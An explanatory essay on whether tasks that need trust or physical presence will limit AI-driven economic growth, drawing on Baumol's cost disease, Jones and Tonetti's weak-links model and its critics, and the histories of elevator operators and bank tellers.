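# Trust and physical presence as bottlenecks on AI-driven economic growth

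## The argument and the economics behind it

Some economists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to raise economic growth slowly, partly because some work depends on trust or physical presence. A patient may want a doctor who is accountable for the diagnosis, and a burst pipe needs someone in the building. They argue that if AI can't provide trust or presence, it can't speed up the whole economy very much, however good it gets at everything else. Estimates of AI's effect on growth vary widely. Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, guesses that AI will raise annual growth by half a percentage point. In models by the research group Epoch AI, annual growth passes 20 percent once AI automates roughly 30 percent of tasks. The economist Luis Garicano, in Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe's problems?*, considers that prediction excessively optimistic.

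The cautious side argues that faster growth from AI will be delayed, and it starts from history. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time, and none of them visibly changed the trend. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones doesn't take this as proof that growth will stay at 2 percent, and thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed it up.

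The strongest form of the argument assumes that AI is excellent. Jobs and economies are both bundles of tasks. AI makes some tasks nearly free, but others still need people. Because the finished product requires both, slow improvement in the human tasks limits total output. Economists call such tasks bottlenecks or weak links. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this in 1993 and named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Better AI doesn't weaken the argument and may strengthen it. Cowen told The Economist, in a remark reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), that the stronger the AI, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you."

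### Why a task might still need a person

There are four quite different reasons, and they matter separately because better AI would remove some of them more easily than others.

Sometimes the customer wants a human. Daniel Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, uses chess as the example. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. After first losing to it, Kasparov wondered whether people would go on playing or watching chess if the best player was a machine. They did, and by 2022 the game was more popular than it had been for decades. Spectators cared who was making the moves. No improvement in chess programs could change that, so better AI alone can't remove this bottleneck, although a cheap and very good substitute may tempt some customers away. (The demand may also grow as people get richer, as Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects.)

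In other cases someone must answer for errors. European aviation rules require human pilots on the flight deck at all times, even though autopilots can handle most of a flight. Susskind describes a related moral limit, where people believe a human ought to make the judgment, whatever a machine could do. Better AI doesn't settle whom a court can hold liable or a regulator can discipline. That takes a change in the law, or a firm willing to accept liability for its machines. But the stated reasons for such rules are often partly technical. According to Silicon Continent, the European regulator halted progress towards single-pilot flight on the ground that systems aren't yet smart enough to replace the second pilot. A better system could overcome that objection.

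The need to check AI's work is another bottleneck. Cowen supposes that AI produces good ideas for drugs ten times faster. The number of new drugs then depends on how fast the regulator approves them. Better AI can do some of the checking, and some work is easy to check (multiplying a matrix by its supposed inverse shows at once whether the answer is right). A drug trial is harder to speed up because researchers have to wait to see whether patients get better. And if people don't trust the AI that did the work, they may not trust the AI that checked it either.

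The last reason is that some work requires physical presence. Transformer's *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* divides the economy into an "intelligence" sector, where people can work remotely by processing information, and a physical sector, where they have to be present in person. Software alone can't lift a patient, and although better AI could control a better robot, somebody still has to build that robot cheaply enough. Susskind mentions robots that fold laundry more productively than people but still lose out to human cleaners on cost.

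Susskind also gives a reason for human work that is easy to confuse with these. Even if machines did everything better, leaving people idle would be wasteful, so people would do whatever they were least bad at. That might keep them employed, but it wouldn't hold growth back in the same way, because a machine could take over the work whenever it was worth the cost.

### Baumol's cost disease

The economics behind this argument began with *Performing Arts*, a 1966 book in which William Baumol and William Bowen asked why live performances by orchestras and theaters kept getting more expensive. Output per hour in the economy as a whole had risen by about 2 percent a year for half a century, but musicians could not match that growth. Their example, quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, was a 45-minute Schubert quartet, which still took four players a total of about three hours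 of labor to perform live. Yet the players' pay had to keep up with wages elsewhere, or they would eventually find other work.

The Baumol effect can be large. Inside the Arts' *Baumol Effect Is A Blessing, Not A Disease* quotes a calculation by the economist Alex Tabarrok for a Beethoven quartet that takes 2.66 hours of labor. At the average hourly wage of 1826, which Tabarrok puts at $1.14, that labor cost about $3. At a modern wage of $26.44, it costs about $70. The quartet takes as much labor as it did in 1826, but the musicians' time is worth more because the rest of the economy has become more productive.

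Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned this into a model of a whole economy. He divided activities by the role labor plays in them. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can keep cutting those hours. In teaching or live music, the labor is more or less the product, and cutting it seems to lower quality. The model therefore has two sectors. In the stagnant sector, output is Y₁ = aL₁, where L₁ is the number of workers and a is constant. In the progressive sector, output is Y₂ = bL₂eʳᵗ, so output per worker grows at rate r. Wages in both sectors also rise at rate r.

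Unit cost is the wage divided by output per worker. In the progressive sector, both rise at the same rate, so unit cost stays flat. In the stagnant sector, nothing offsets the higher wage, so unit cost rises without limit, an effect known as the cost disease. If customers buy less as the price goes up, the stagnant sector shrinks and may almost disappear, as Baumol thought had happened to stately houses with large staffs. If they insist on keeping the two sectors' outputs in the same proportion, more and more workers have to move into the stagnant sector. With a constant labor force, the economy's growth rate then falls towards zero.

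Slow productivity growth makes an activity a bottleneck only if people are unwilling to do without it. Baumol also thought that advances in one sector could affect the other. Jet travel had made visiting lecturers more productive, and broadcasting and recording had created close substitutes for live concerts.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, tested the theory in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008) with US industry data from 1948 to 2001. Industries with slow productivity growth clearly had rising relative prices, as the model predicts, and their real output fell relative to the rest. The evidence on jobs was more mixed. Industries with fast productivity growth tended to add hours and employment more slowly, but only outside manufacturing. Nordhaus also found that the economy's shift towards stagnant industries had lowered overall productivity growth. These findings are decent evidence that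 the drag is real. They also count against the extreme case, because customers bought relatively less of what became expensive, and the economy kept growing over the same decades.

### A hundred workers and two goods

A small example shows how strong the drag can be. A hundred workers make two goods. Each worker produces one unit, and people consume the goods strictly one to one, like left and right shoes, so fifty workers make each good and the economy produces 50 pairs.

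Suppose AI raises productivity in making left shoes tenfold. If no workers switched jobs, the economy would produce 500 left shoes and 50 right ones, which is still only 50 pairs, so some workers move to right shoes. The best split puts about 9 workers on left shoes and 91 on right shoes, and output rises to about 91 pairs. With infinite productivity in left shoes, all 100 workers would make right shoes, and the economy would produce 100 pairs. A tenfold improvement in half the economy therefore raises output by 82 percent, and any further improvement in that half can add only another 10 percent.

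The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes a similar case, in which AI makes writing think-pieces a hundred times faster, does nothing for construction, and perhaps doubles the economy. The two goods needn't start out the same size. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). If 2 of the hundred workers wrote software and it became free, those 2 could join the other 98, and output would rise by about 2 percent.

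The result depends on the goods being shoes, which people use in pairs. Economists measure how easily one good replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of the quantities consumed changes when the relative price changes by 1 percent. In the example, the first good becomes ten times cheaper relative to the second, but people still consume one of each, so σ is 0. If they instead consumed ten times as much of the first good relative to the second, σ would be 1. The table shows the same experiment for other values of σ, using the standard formula with a constant σ and equal weights. Output is counted in pairs, or in any other mix that people value as much as a pair.

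| σ | Output before | Output after a tenfold rise | Workers then making the second good | Output with infinite productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strictly one to one) | 50 | 91 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 115 | 76 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 148 | 56 | 51,200 |
| 1 | 50 | 158 | 50 | no limit |
| 2 | 50 | 275 | 9 | no limit |
| Perfect substitutes | 50 | 500 | 0 | no limit |

When σ is above 1, workers leave the second good and the economy keeps growing as AI improves. When σ is below 1, workers move into the second good and output has a ceiling. This is why *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti 2026), which uses simulations to quantify weak links, treats every task as essential when σ is below 1. But the height of the ceiling depends on how far below 1 σ is. At 0.5 the ceiling is four times the starting output, and at 0.9 it is about a thousand times, which is hardly a constraint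 that anyone alive would notice. Knowing only that tasks are complements, meaning that σ is below 1, is therefore not enough to determine how large the drag on growth will be.

σ can also change over time. Coey (2025) objects to arguments from cost disease partly because production methods aren't fixed and people have strong incentives to invent substitutes for whatever the slow sector makes. In the one-to-one case, the second good ends up taking 91 percent of all spending, so anyone who invented a substitute for it would become very rich. I find no equally general argument that such substitutes won't be invented, only particular goods that have been hard to replace.

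### Ceilings, growth rates and time

A ceiling of 100 pairs limits the level of output, but output can still grow very fast on the way up. It would grow by almost 13 percent a year if the tenfold improvement took five years, and by about 2 percent a year if it took thirty. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) describes the light bulb as an invention of this type. Productivity growth rose while its use spread and then fell back, but output per hour was permanently higher.

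A limit on the growth rate works differently. Suppose productivity in the first good rises by 20 percent a year forever. By Baumol's formula, the economy grows at 10 percent a year at first, but at less than 2 percent by the time productivity in the first good has risen tenfold. If productivity in the second good also rises, by 1 percent a year, output no longer has a ceiling, but its growth eventually settles near 1 percent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI research, where the tasks that lag behind eventually limit the speed of overall progress. Coey points out that slow growth at that stage can follow a radical transformation of large parts of the economy and a big rise in living standards.

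The argument so far assumes that only people can make the second good. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) sets out what it would take for that to last. It defines a task as a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of the task or the value of one more unit of it. For human labor to remain necessary even with unlimited computing power, at least one essential physical task must be infinitely costly to automate, which is a very strong assumption. A task that is merely expensive to automate is a slow bottleneck that ends when the cost falls far enough.

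Slow bottlenecks can still shape growth for a long time if there are many of them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones model a case with σ below 1 in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. When the number of tasks that need people halves, each remaining task gets twice as many workers. Growth is then steady, neither exploding nor stalling, and in their example workers still earn about two thirds of national income when almost everything is automated. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy where automation spreads fast enough to overcome the cost disease, and the economy approaches full automation even though its tasks are complements. Whether automation or the cost disease dominates depends on how fast the number of tasks that need people falls, and Aghion and colleagues wrote that economists did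 not know enough to say which would.

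## Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model

In the 2019 model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, permanent bottlenecks can limit growth, but growth can explode if machines learn to do every task, including the research behind new ideas. Their model cannot show how long either outcome would take, because they chose the speed of automation themselves and assumed that machines never get better at a task after taking it over.

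Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both economists at Stanford, have tried to replace those assumptions with measurements. In the first half of their paper, they use American data to estimate how much of the growth since 1950 came from automation. In the second half, they use their model to project what AI might do. The paper is still a draft, and its numbers changed several times during 2026. These changes help show which results hold under new assumptions.

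### How a task passes from people to machines

Output in the model comes from a fixed list of tasks, combined with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1. On a farm, the list might include tilling the soil and planting the seed. Inventions change how people do a task but don't lengthen the list. Tilling remained the same task as farmers went from working by hand to using an ox and a plow, and then a GPS-guided tractor.

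In the model, a machine can fully replace a worker within a single task, although one task can't fully replace another. The output of task i is Yᵢ = ψₖᵢKᵢ + ψₗᵢLᵢ, where K is the amount of capital (machines and software), L is the amount of labor, and each ψ is the output one unit of capital or labor produces in that task. The firm uses whichever is cheaper per unit of output. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and checks 10 invoices, or $3 per invoice. A machine that costs $8 an hour and checks 2 invoices costs $4 per invoice, so the worker keeps the task. Once the machine can check 3 an hour, its cost falls to $2.67 per invoice and the firm switches. A rise in wages could have the same effect.

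At the exact point of the switch, the two cost the same, so switching saves nothing by itself. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps getting better and the worker mostly doesn't. (Jones and Tonetti doubt that a college graduate without a computer is much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate in 1950 was.) They therefore split growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output growth that more capital and labor don't explain, into two parts:

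TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

The baseline covers people's own improvement plus everything else, such as better product quality.

Capital's share falls as machines get better at the tasks they already do, because those tasks become cheaper and, with σ below 1, make up a smaller share of spending. It rises as machines take over more tasks. If machines took over no new tasks, they would keep improving at work that accounted for less and less of the economy, which is how Baumol's cost disease affects a sector with fast productivity growth.

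### What automation did for growth after 1950

Between 1950 and 2023, TFP in American private business grew by 1.2 percent a year. Capital received about 35 percent of income, and Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each was doing. Multiplying that gap by capital's share gives about 1.3 points a year, slightly more than total TFP growth, so the baseline is −0.1 points.

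Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950, so that the machines of that year kept improving at their historical pace but no further tasks passed from people to machines. Without further automation, 87 percent of later TFP growth would have disappeared, and capital's share of income, which was 42 percent by 2023, would have fallen to almost nothing. The data for individual industries start in 1987. Stopping automation that year would have removed about half of TFP growth in retail and software, 57 percent in motor vehicles and 20 percent in computers. These figures are lower partly because the lost growth had less time to build up. The exercise holds the pace of machine improvement fixed, although companies would presumably have done different research if they couldn't automate anything new.

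If this is right, growth after 1950 came mainly from removing bottlenecks and only a little from machines getting better at work they already did. AI's effect on growth would then depend more on how many new tasks it takes over than on how well it does the first ones.

A weak point in the estimate is the automation rate, the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. No statistical agency records it, so Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They had it list a hundred or more essential tasks for each sector and estimate, decade by decade, how far firms had automated each one. Its estimates for private business were about a third of tasks automated in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which implies that machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. The January version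 of their paper opened with a disclaimer that called this use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

Output per worker, adjusted for labor's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. When machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on the remaining ones, which in the model raises this growth rate by the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. With an automation rate of 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, that is 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.4 points. Automation therefore accounts for all of the growth, leaving −0.1 points for the baseline. If the true automation rate were half as high, automation would explain only 1.2 points and the baseline would be 1.1, nearly all of TFP growth. The machines' advantage over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

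Jones and Tonetti report that last number in a robustness check but leave the entry for lost growth blank. Their formula gives a rough estimate. Capital's share could have fallen by at most 42 points, and 42 percent of 0.1 is about 0.04 points of growth a year. The minimum loss from freezing automation would then be under 4 percent of TFP growth instead of 87 percent.

The choice of σ matters less here. The lost share is 57 percent at 0.1 and 134 percent at 0.5, where productivity would have fallen. The direction of the finding is still believable, since combine harvesters and welding robots clearly replaced a lot of labor. But the 87 percent figure is only as reliable as a chatbot's estimate of what machines did in the 1950s, and an error of a factor of two would be enough to make it wrong.

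### What infinitely good AI would add

The model also gives a simple answer for how much output would rise in a more extreme case, where AI becomes infinitely productive at some group of tasks overnight.

Let s be the share of total costs that now goes to those tasks. The model combines the two groups of tasks, those AI takes over and the rest, as

Y^(−p) = (term for AI's tasks) + (term for the rest), where p = (1 − σ)/σ.

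In a competitive economy, AI's tasks make up a fraction s of that sum and the rest make up 1 − s. Each term is an amount of output raised to the power −p, which is negative when σ is below 1. As the output of AI's tasks goes to infinity, their term therefore goes to zero. The sum falls to 1 − s of what it was, and solving for Y gives

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

For software, s is 2 percent. For cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, Jones and Tonetti use half of labor's two-thirds share of income, so s is one third.

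| σ | Infinitely productive software (s = 2%) | Infinitely productive cognitive work (s = one third) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |

The top right figure shows that even if AI could do all the country's office work, instantly and in unlimited amounts, output would rise by less than a fifth. In the same column, the gain grows more than tenfold as σ rises from 0.3 to 0.75.

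People who quote these results don't always use the same σ. In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, Jones said that infinite software would make the country just 2 percent richer, which is the result for a σ of 0.5. Conversable Economist reports a calculation from Jones's summer 2026 article in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and output rises by 19 percent. The table shows that gain for a third of the economy. For half the economy, a 19 percent gain requires a σ of about 0.2, and a σ of 0.3 would give 35 percent.

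A bigger limitation is that the formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, so it assumes that people whose work is automated don't move to other tasks. In the shoe example, most of the gain came from such moves. Suppose that cognitive workers are half of all labor, and that they all switch to the remaining human tasks and do them as well as the people already there. With the capital stock unchanged and σ at 0.3, output would rise by 48 percent, compared with 19 percent if nobody changes jobs. Not all accountants will make good electricians, especially in the first year, so the actual gain is probably between the two.

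The same applies to a still more extreme case, in which AI takes over 95 percent of all tasks and does them infinitely well. Output then rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), or about 3.6 at σ = 0.3. If people had done all the tasks to begin with and all of them then moved into the last 5 percent, each remaining task would have twenty times as many workers, and output would be about 72 times as high. Income is far higher in the second case, but the growth rate afterwards is the same in both. Once the machines' tasks cost nothing, output can grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining 5 percent, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year.

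### Two simulations of the future

The second half of the paper adds research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, which produces ideas that make machines much better and people slightly better. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. They assume that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automating one automates the other. They don't measure research separately. Jones explains in his slides for an October 2025 talk that this would be harder because it would require measuring the output of ideas (Hoover Institution, 2025).

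Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds. In the slow calibration, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the fast one, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where they outpaced people by 9.5 percentage points a year. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3 in both. Each calibration has three possible outcomes: machines eventually do every task, 3 percent of tasks stay human forever, or the human share keeps shrinking without reaching zero.

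In the slow case that Jones presented in May 2026, growth in income per person rises from 2.0 percent a year in 2020 to 2.3 percent in 2040, 2.6 percent in 2060 and 3.0 percent in 2080. Income in 2060 is 15 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. An acceleration that small would be hard to distinguish from ordinary booms and recessions.

The fast case is another world. Growth is 4.7 percent at the start, 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040, by which time income is about three times what the old trend would have given. By 2050 it is more than 23 times as high. In the March version, Jones and Tonetti find that income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. (No real economy can do this. AI won't create more land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist points out, and the model leaves them out.)

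The simulation of the fast case starts in 2020 with growth of almost 5 percent, which did not happen. If the whole economy began today to behave like the computer industry, growth would reach 13 percent in the mid-2040s. The explosion would still take about 40 years from the start. Jones and Tonetti regard that as slow, but most other readers would find 13 percent growth after 20 years more striking.

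In the slow case, where automation continues at historical speeds, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or 3 percent of tasks stay human. A permanent bottleneck starts to limit growth only when machines have taken over nearly everything else, which is a long way off at that pace. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, Balsinde (2026) describes the result as explosive growth with a 75-year delay, and puts infinite income about two centuries away if machines end up doing everything.

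If the slow calibration is right, nobody will be able to tell from growth statistics this century whether any task will always require humans, and the answer will hardly affect growth over that period. Growth will depend mainly on how quickly machines take over the tasks they can eventually do. In the fast calibration, permanent bottlenecks become important within a few decades, because they alone prevent explosive growth.

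Growth in the very long run is less certain than it looks in the charts. Jones and Tonetti measure the flywheel's strength with one number, Φ. When Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth, and when Φ is above 1, growth explodes. In March they put Φ at 2.06 for the fast case and 0.95 for the slow one. With population growing at 1 percent a year, the slow economy in which the human share keeps shrinking would therefore slowly approach growth of 19 percent. But Φ is roughly the sum of people's improvement and the automation effect, divided by the initial growth of total output, which here is (0.5 + 2.4)/3. If ChatGPT's automation rate were halved and nothing else changed, Φ would drop to about 0.57 and growth would settle near 1.3 percent, below today's rate.

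The long-run outcome also changed between drafts, while the forecast for 2060 barely moved. In Jones and Tonetti's January version, Φ was above 1 even on historical patterns, so the economy was headed for an explosion, but by March it no longer was. Income in 2060 was forecast to be 19 percent above trend in the January draft, 13 percent in March and 15 percent in May. The model is much better at ruling out a sudden takeoff on historical patterns than at predicting where the economy ends up.

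### What the critics dispute

Coey (2026) replied to the January figures in March, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. Coey expects the growth accounting to become a standard reference but doubts that the forecasts will change any optimist's mind. Nothing about the model is particularly "AI", and its parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. Economists fit it to decades of data and extrapolate, while AI researchers think the last three to five years brought new information that should outweigh much of that history. If the AI researchers are right, fitting the model more carefully to the period before 2023 won't settle the disagreement.

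Coey suggests several updates to the model, including letting companies aim their research at bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's version, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would put the most effort where the savings are largest. The point is fair, but firms had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, so the historical automation rate already includes its effects. The objection matters only if the incentive gets stronger, as it should when most spending goes to a few human tasks.

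Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get harder to find as the stock of ideas grows, and they take the strength of this effect from earlier research (in their notation, ϕ = −2). Coey also asks why it should stay the same when AI can search and recombine everything that scientists have written. The slow calibration is very sensitive to this. If ϕ rose from −2 to −1, with nothing else changed, Φ would go from 0.95 to about 1.4 and growth would eventually explode, though not soon. With initial growth of 2 percent, the paper's rough formula for the waiting time, 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth), gives more than a century. If anything, that is too short, since the same formula gives 23 years for the fast case and the full simulation gives 40.

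Coey would also add digital workers as a third kind of input, which firms could build up separately from ordinary machines and people. The existing model can represent an AI worker as very productive capital, but it can't represent a worker that becomes available for thousands of tasks at once and whose numbers can grow as fast as firms can buy chips. Adding such workers could make automation much faster than 1.7 percent a year. The effect would be much smaller for tasks that need a body or that customers want a person to do, where a digital worker's productivity might be close to zero.

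Coey's last suggestion is more relevant to those tasks. In the model, either a machine or a person does each task alone, but if people use AI while doing the bottleneck tasks, better AI speeds up those tasks too. An electrician with a good AI diagnostic assistant still has to be in the building but may finish sooner. Jones and Tonetti's figure for how fast people improve, only 0.5 percent a year, which they chose by introspection, would then be too low. Coey hasn't built any of these extensions into a working model and acknowledges that suggesting them is much easier than doing so.

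A blogger writing as Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak in 2026, accepts the model but rejects the inputs. Jones's fast case has growth of 13 percent in 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30 percent. The blogger attributes nearly all of the gap to when robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person. The blogger expects this around 2030 and reads the slow calibration as implying the 2040s or later. Once robots can do the work, σ between human and machine tasks stops mattering, because the human tasks are no longer the weak links. Energy and other physical limits would become the weak links instead.

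The reasoning holds within the model, where an economy with no essential human tasks does grow explosively. Jones and Tonetti's simulations also support the blogger's emphasis on the speed of automation, since σ is the same in both calibrations but growth in 2040 is 2.3 percent in one and 13 percent in the other. This result is in tension with another claim in the post, that Jones's slow growth comes almost entirely from a low σ.

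The support for the date is much weaker. The blogger extrapolates from benchmarks in which AI completes increasingly long computer tasks, and asserts that the pattern will carry over to physical tasks. The direct evidence is two research papers on robot dexterity, plus the judgment that only ordinary hardware engineering remains. That may be correct, but such engineering can take a long time, and the robots also have to be cheap enough.

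Jones and Tonetti name five kinds of work that they expect people to keep for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sports. The blogger expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth requires. Neither side separates work that is hard for machines from work that people want done by a person. Rewiring is hard because of the crawl spaces and old walls, while kindergarten classes and sports might stay human even if robots were capable, because parents and fans want people there. In the model, both appear as low machine productivity, although a better robot would solve only the rewiring problem. The blogger concedes that dementia care and sports may resist automation but argues that growth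 doesn't depend on them. With σ well below 1, that isn't a safe assumption, because the cost disease would still apply to any care that people insisted on getting from a person.

### Whether an old σ applies to AI

Jones and Tonetti defend their σ of 0.3 with two kinds of evidence. The first is a large literature on how easily firms substitute capital for labor. They cite a survey of such studies that argues for an average of 0.3, and two more recent papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits because firms can respond to a wage rise by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labor look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. This is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't single out 0.3. If the true value were 0.7, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by about 158 percent, even before anyone changed jobs.

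The second kind of evidence comes from computers. Computing has become far cheaper and more widespread since the 1970s, but its share of income rose only from 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computing substituted easily for other things, its share should have risen sharply. Instead, prices fell faster than use expanded, as σ below 1 predicts. This evidence is more relevant to AI than the first kind because it covers an enormous fall in cost, whereas studies of capital and labor mostly cover modest changes in wages and prices.

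σ should carry over because it describes how tasks fit together, which doesn't depend on who does them. For example, a hospital that gets its scans read for free still needs someone to lift the patients.

But firms can reorganize work to need less of the scarce task. A bank can move customers to an app, and a hospital can treat some patients at home. Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks, and technology improves how people do each one but never lets them drop any. Such reorganization would show up as a higher σ, but it takes years, so estimates based on shorter periods would miss much of it. AI might speed it up by helping to design the new arrangements. However, the computer figures already include decades of reorganization around cheap computing, and computing's share of income still fell.

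The draft's value for σ has meanwhile moved in the other direction. Bayesian Investor quotes 0.2 from a later version, which fits the calculation in Jones's summer article. At 0.2, infinitely productive cognitive work would add only 11 percent to output before anyone changed jobs. Both values are extrapolated from machines that could do a limited range of tasks. Firms have never had to reorganize around a machine that could do most office work. The closest thing to an experiment may be the spring of 2020, when millions of people suddenly had to do without tasks that required being in the same room.

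## Elevator operators and bank tellers

In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can take over tasks, but the tasks never disappear. This describes elevator operators well, because passengers still need something to run the elevator and a machine now does it. It doesn't describe bank tellers, because most customers stopped needing what a teller does. Both jobs continued for decades after the first machines meant to replace them were introduced, so they are a fair test of how long a trust bottleneck lasts.

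The economist James Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010. He could attribute only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. Many other occupations had disappeared, usually because people no longer wanted the service (boardinghouse keepers) or because a newer technology made it obsolete (telegraph operators).

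### How long passengers were afraid

*Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015) tells the popular version of the story, in which the public took more than 50 years to trust driverless elevators. The industry had a working one by 1900, but people hated it. They stepped in, saw no operator and stepped out again. In 1945, a strike by operators brought New York to a halt, and building owners demanded a change. The industry won passengers over with a recorded voice, a big red stop button and advertisements that showed children and grandmothers riding alone.

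The best evidence that passengers really did fear automatic elevators comes from 1954. That summer Westinghouse put a "Phantom Voice," one of whose messages began "Be calm," into one of the ten automatic elevators in a new Manhattan office building. The New Yorker tried it out, and the historian Lee Gray quotes its report in Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*. Most elevators going into the city's big new buildings were automatic, but operators would run them until owners thought the tenants "brave enough to do their own button pushing." These owners had already bought automatic elevators, so the cost of replacing old equipment can't explain why they kept paying operators.

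But fear can't account for the whole 50 years, and much of the wait was presumably for better machines. Gray dates the introduction of operatorless elevators to the 1950s, half a century after Henn's driverless one, and The New Yorker wrote in 1954 that manufacturers had "now" made them more adroit than a human. The machine of 1900 probably couldn't have handled the traffic in a skyscraper. A car that answers one call at a time can serve a small apartment house, but an office tower at nine in the morning needs a bank of cars that divide the calls between them.

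Once those existed, the job disappeared fairly quickly. A 1963 press report, reproduced by Realtime 1960s, cites a union president as saying that New York had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, a fall of 71 percent, or about 9 percent a year. Owners converting their buildings one at a time, as the old equipment wore out, would produce that kind of decline, but so would a fear that faded slowly. Neither Henn nor Gray discusses building codes, union contracts or the price of conversion, so it isn't clear how much of the delay those caused. My best guess is that fear alone kept operators in automatic cars for around ten years.

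The 1963 report also describes a new fear among some young women, who wouldn't board an empty car and waited until half a dozen other people were in it. The operator had apparently been a kind of guard as well, a part of the job that is easy to overlook. The police had no figures showing more crime, and some newer buildings installed television cameras. Passengers lost something they valued, but the operators didn't come back.

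### What the 1945 strike did

The strike was as disruptive as Henn describes. According to a wire report in the Timaru Herald's *Liftmen Strike* (1945), 11,000 elevator operators and other maintenance workers walked out of 975 Manhattan office buildings on September 24, and business suffered in at least 1,575. Office workers climbed the stairs of the Empire State Building, which had 72 elevators. The Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers’ Strike* (1945) reported that both sides accepted arbitration on the fifth day.

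Henn says the strike kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs. If so, each striker idled about 136 other people, an extreme example of a weak link. But missing elevators weren't the only reason people stayed away. The operators' union, SEIU 32BJ, says in *Our History* that about 1.5 million New Yorkers would not cross the picket lines or climb the stairs. Parziale (2021), in a thesis on the strike, also stresses sympathy strikes and respect for picket lines. Automatic elevators would not have brought in workers who refused on principle to enter the building.

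The timing also suggests that the strike wasn't a turning point. New York still had 35,000 operators five years later, and the Phantom Voice came nine years later. The strike may well have persuaded some owners to choose automatic elevators the next time they bought new ones. But many other services switched to self-service in the same period without a famous strike. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, lists supermarkets, laundromats, vending machines and self-service gas stations, and attributes the shift in all of them to rising wages. Operators' wages were presumably rising too, which would have given owners enough reason to switch even without the strike.

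### Why cash machines didn't replace tellers

Bank customers were wary of cash machines at first too. In 1977 Citibank spent $50 million to install them in its branches, and at one branch in Queens a reporter found most customers waiting in line for a teller instead. The wariness didn't last. The machine took 30 seconds and worked at night, and each transaction cost the bank 27 cents, compared with $1.07 for a teller. Oks, who tells this history, reports that the number of machines per million Americans rose from 31 in 1975 to 1,135 by 2000.

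Yet the number of tellers didn't fall. Bessen (2015) gave the explanation that economists have repeated since. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13. That made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Tellers also spent less of the day counting cash and more getting to know customers, especially small-business owners, and selling them other financial products.

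The new branches replaced most of the teller jobs that the machines removed, but not all. With 13 tellers per branch instead of 20, and 1.43 times as many branches, the number of urban tellers would be 0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93 of what it was, a fall of 7 percent. Without the new branches, it would have fallen by 35 percent. Tellers outside these urban branches presumably made up the difference.

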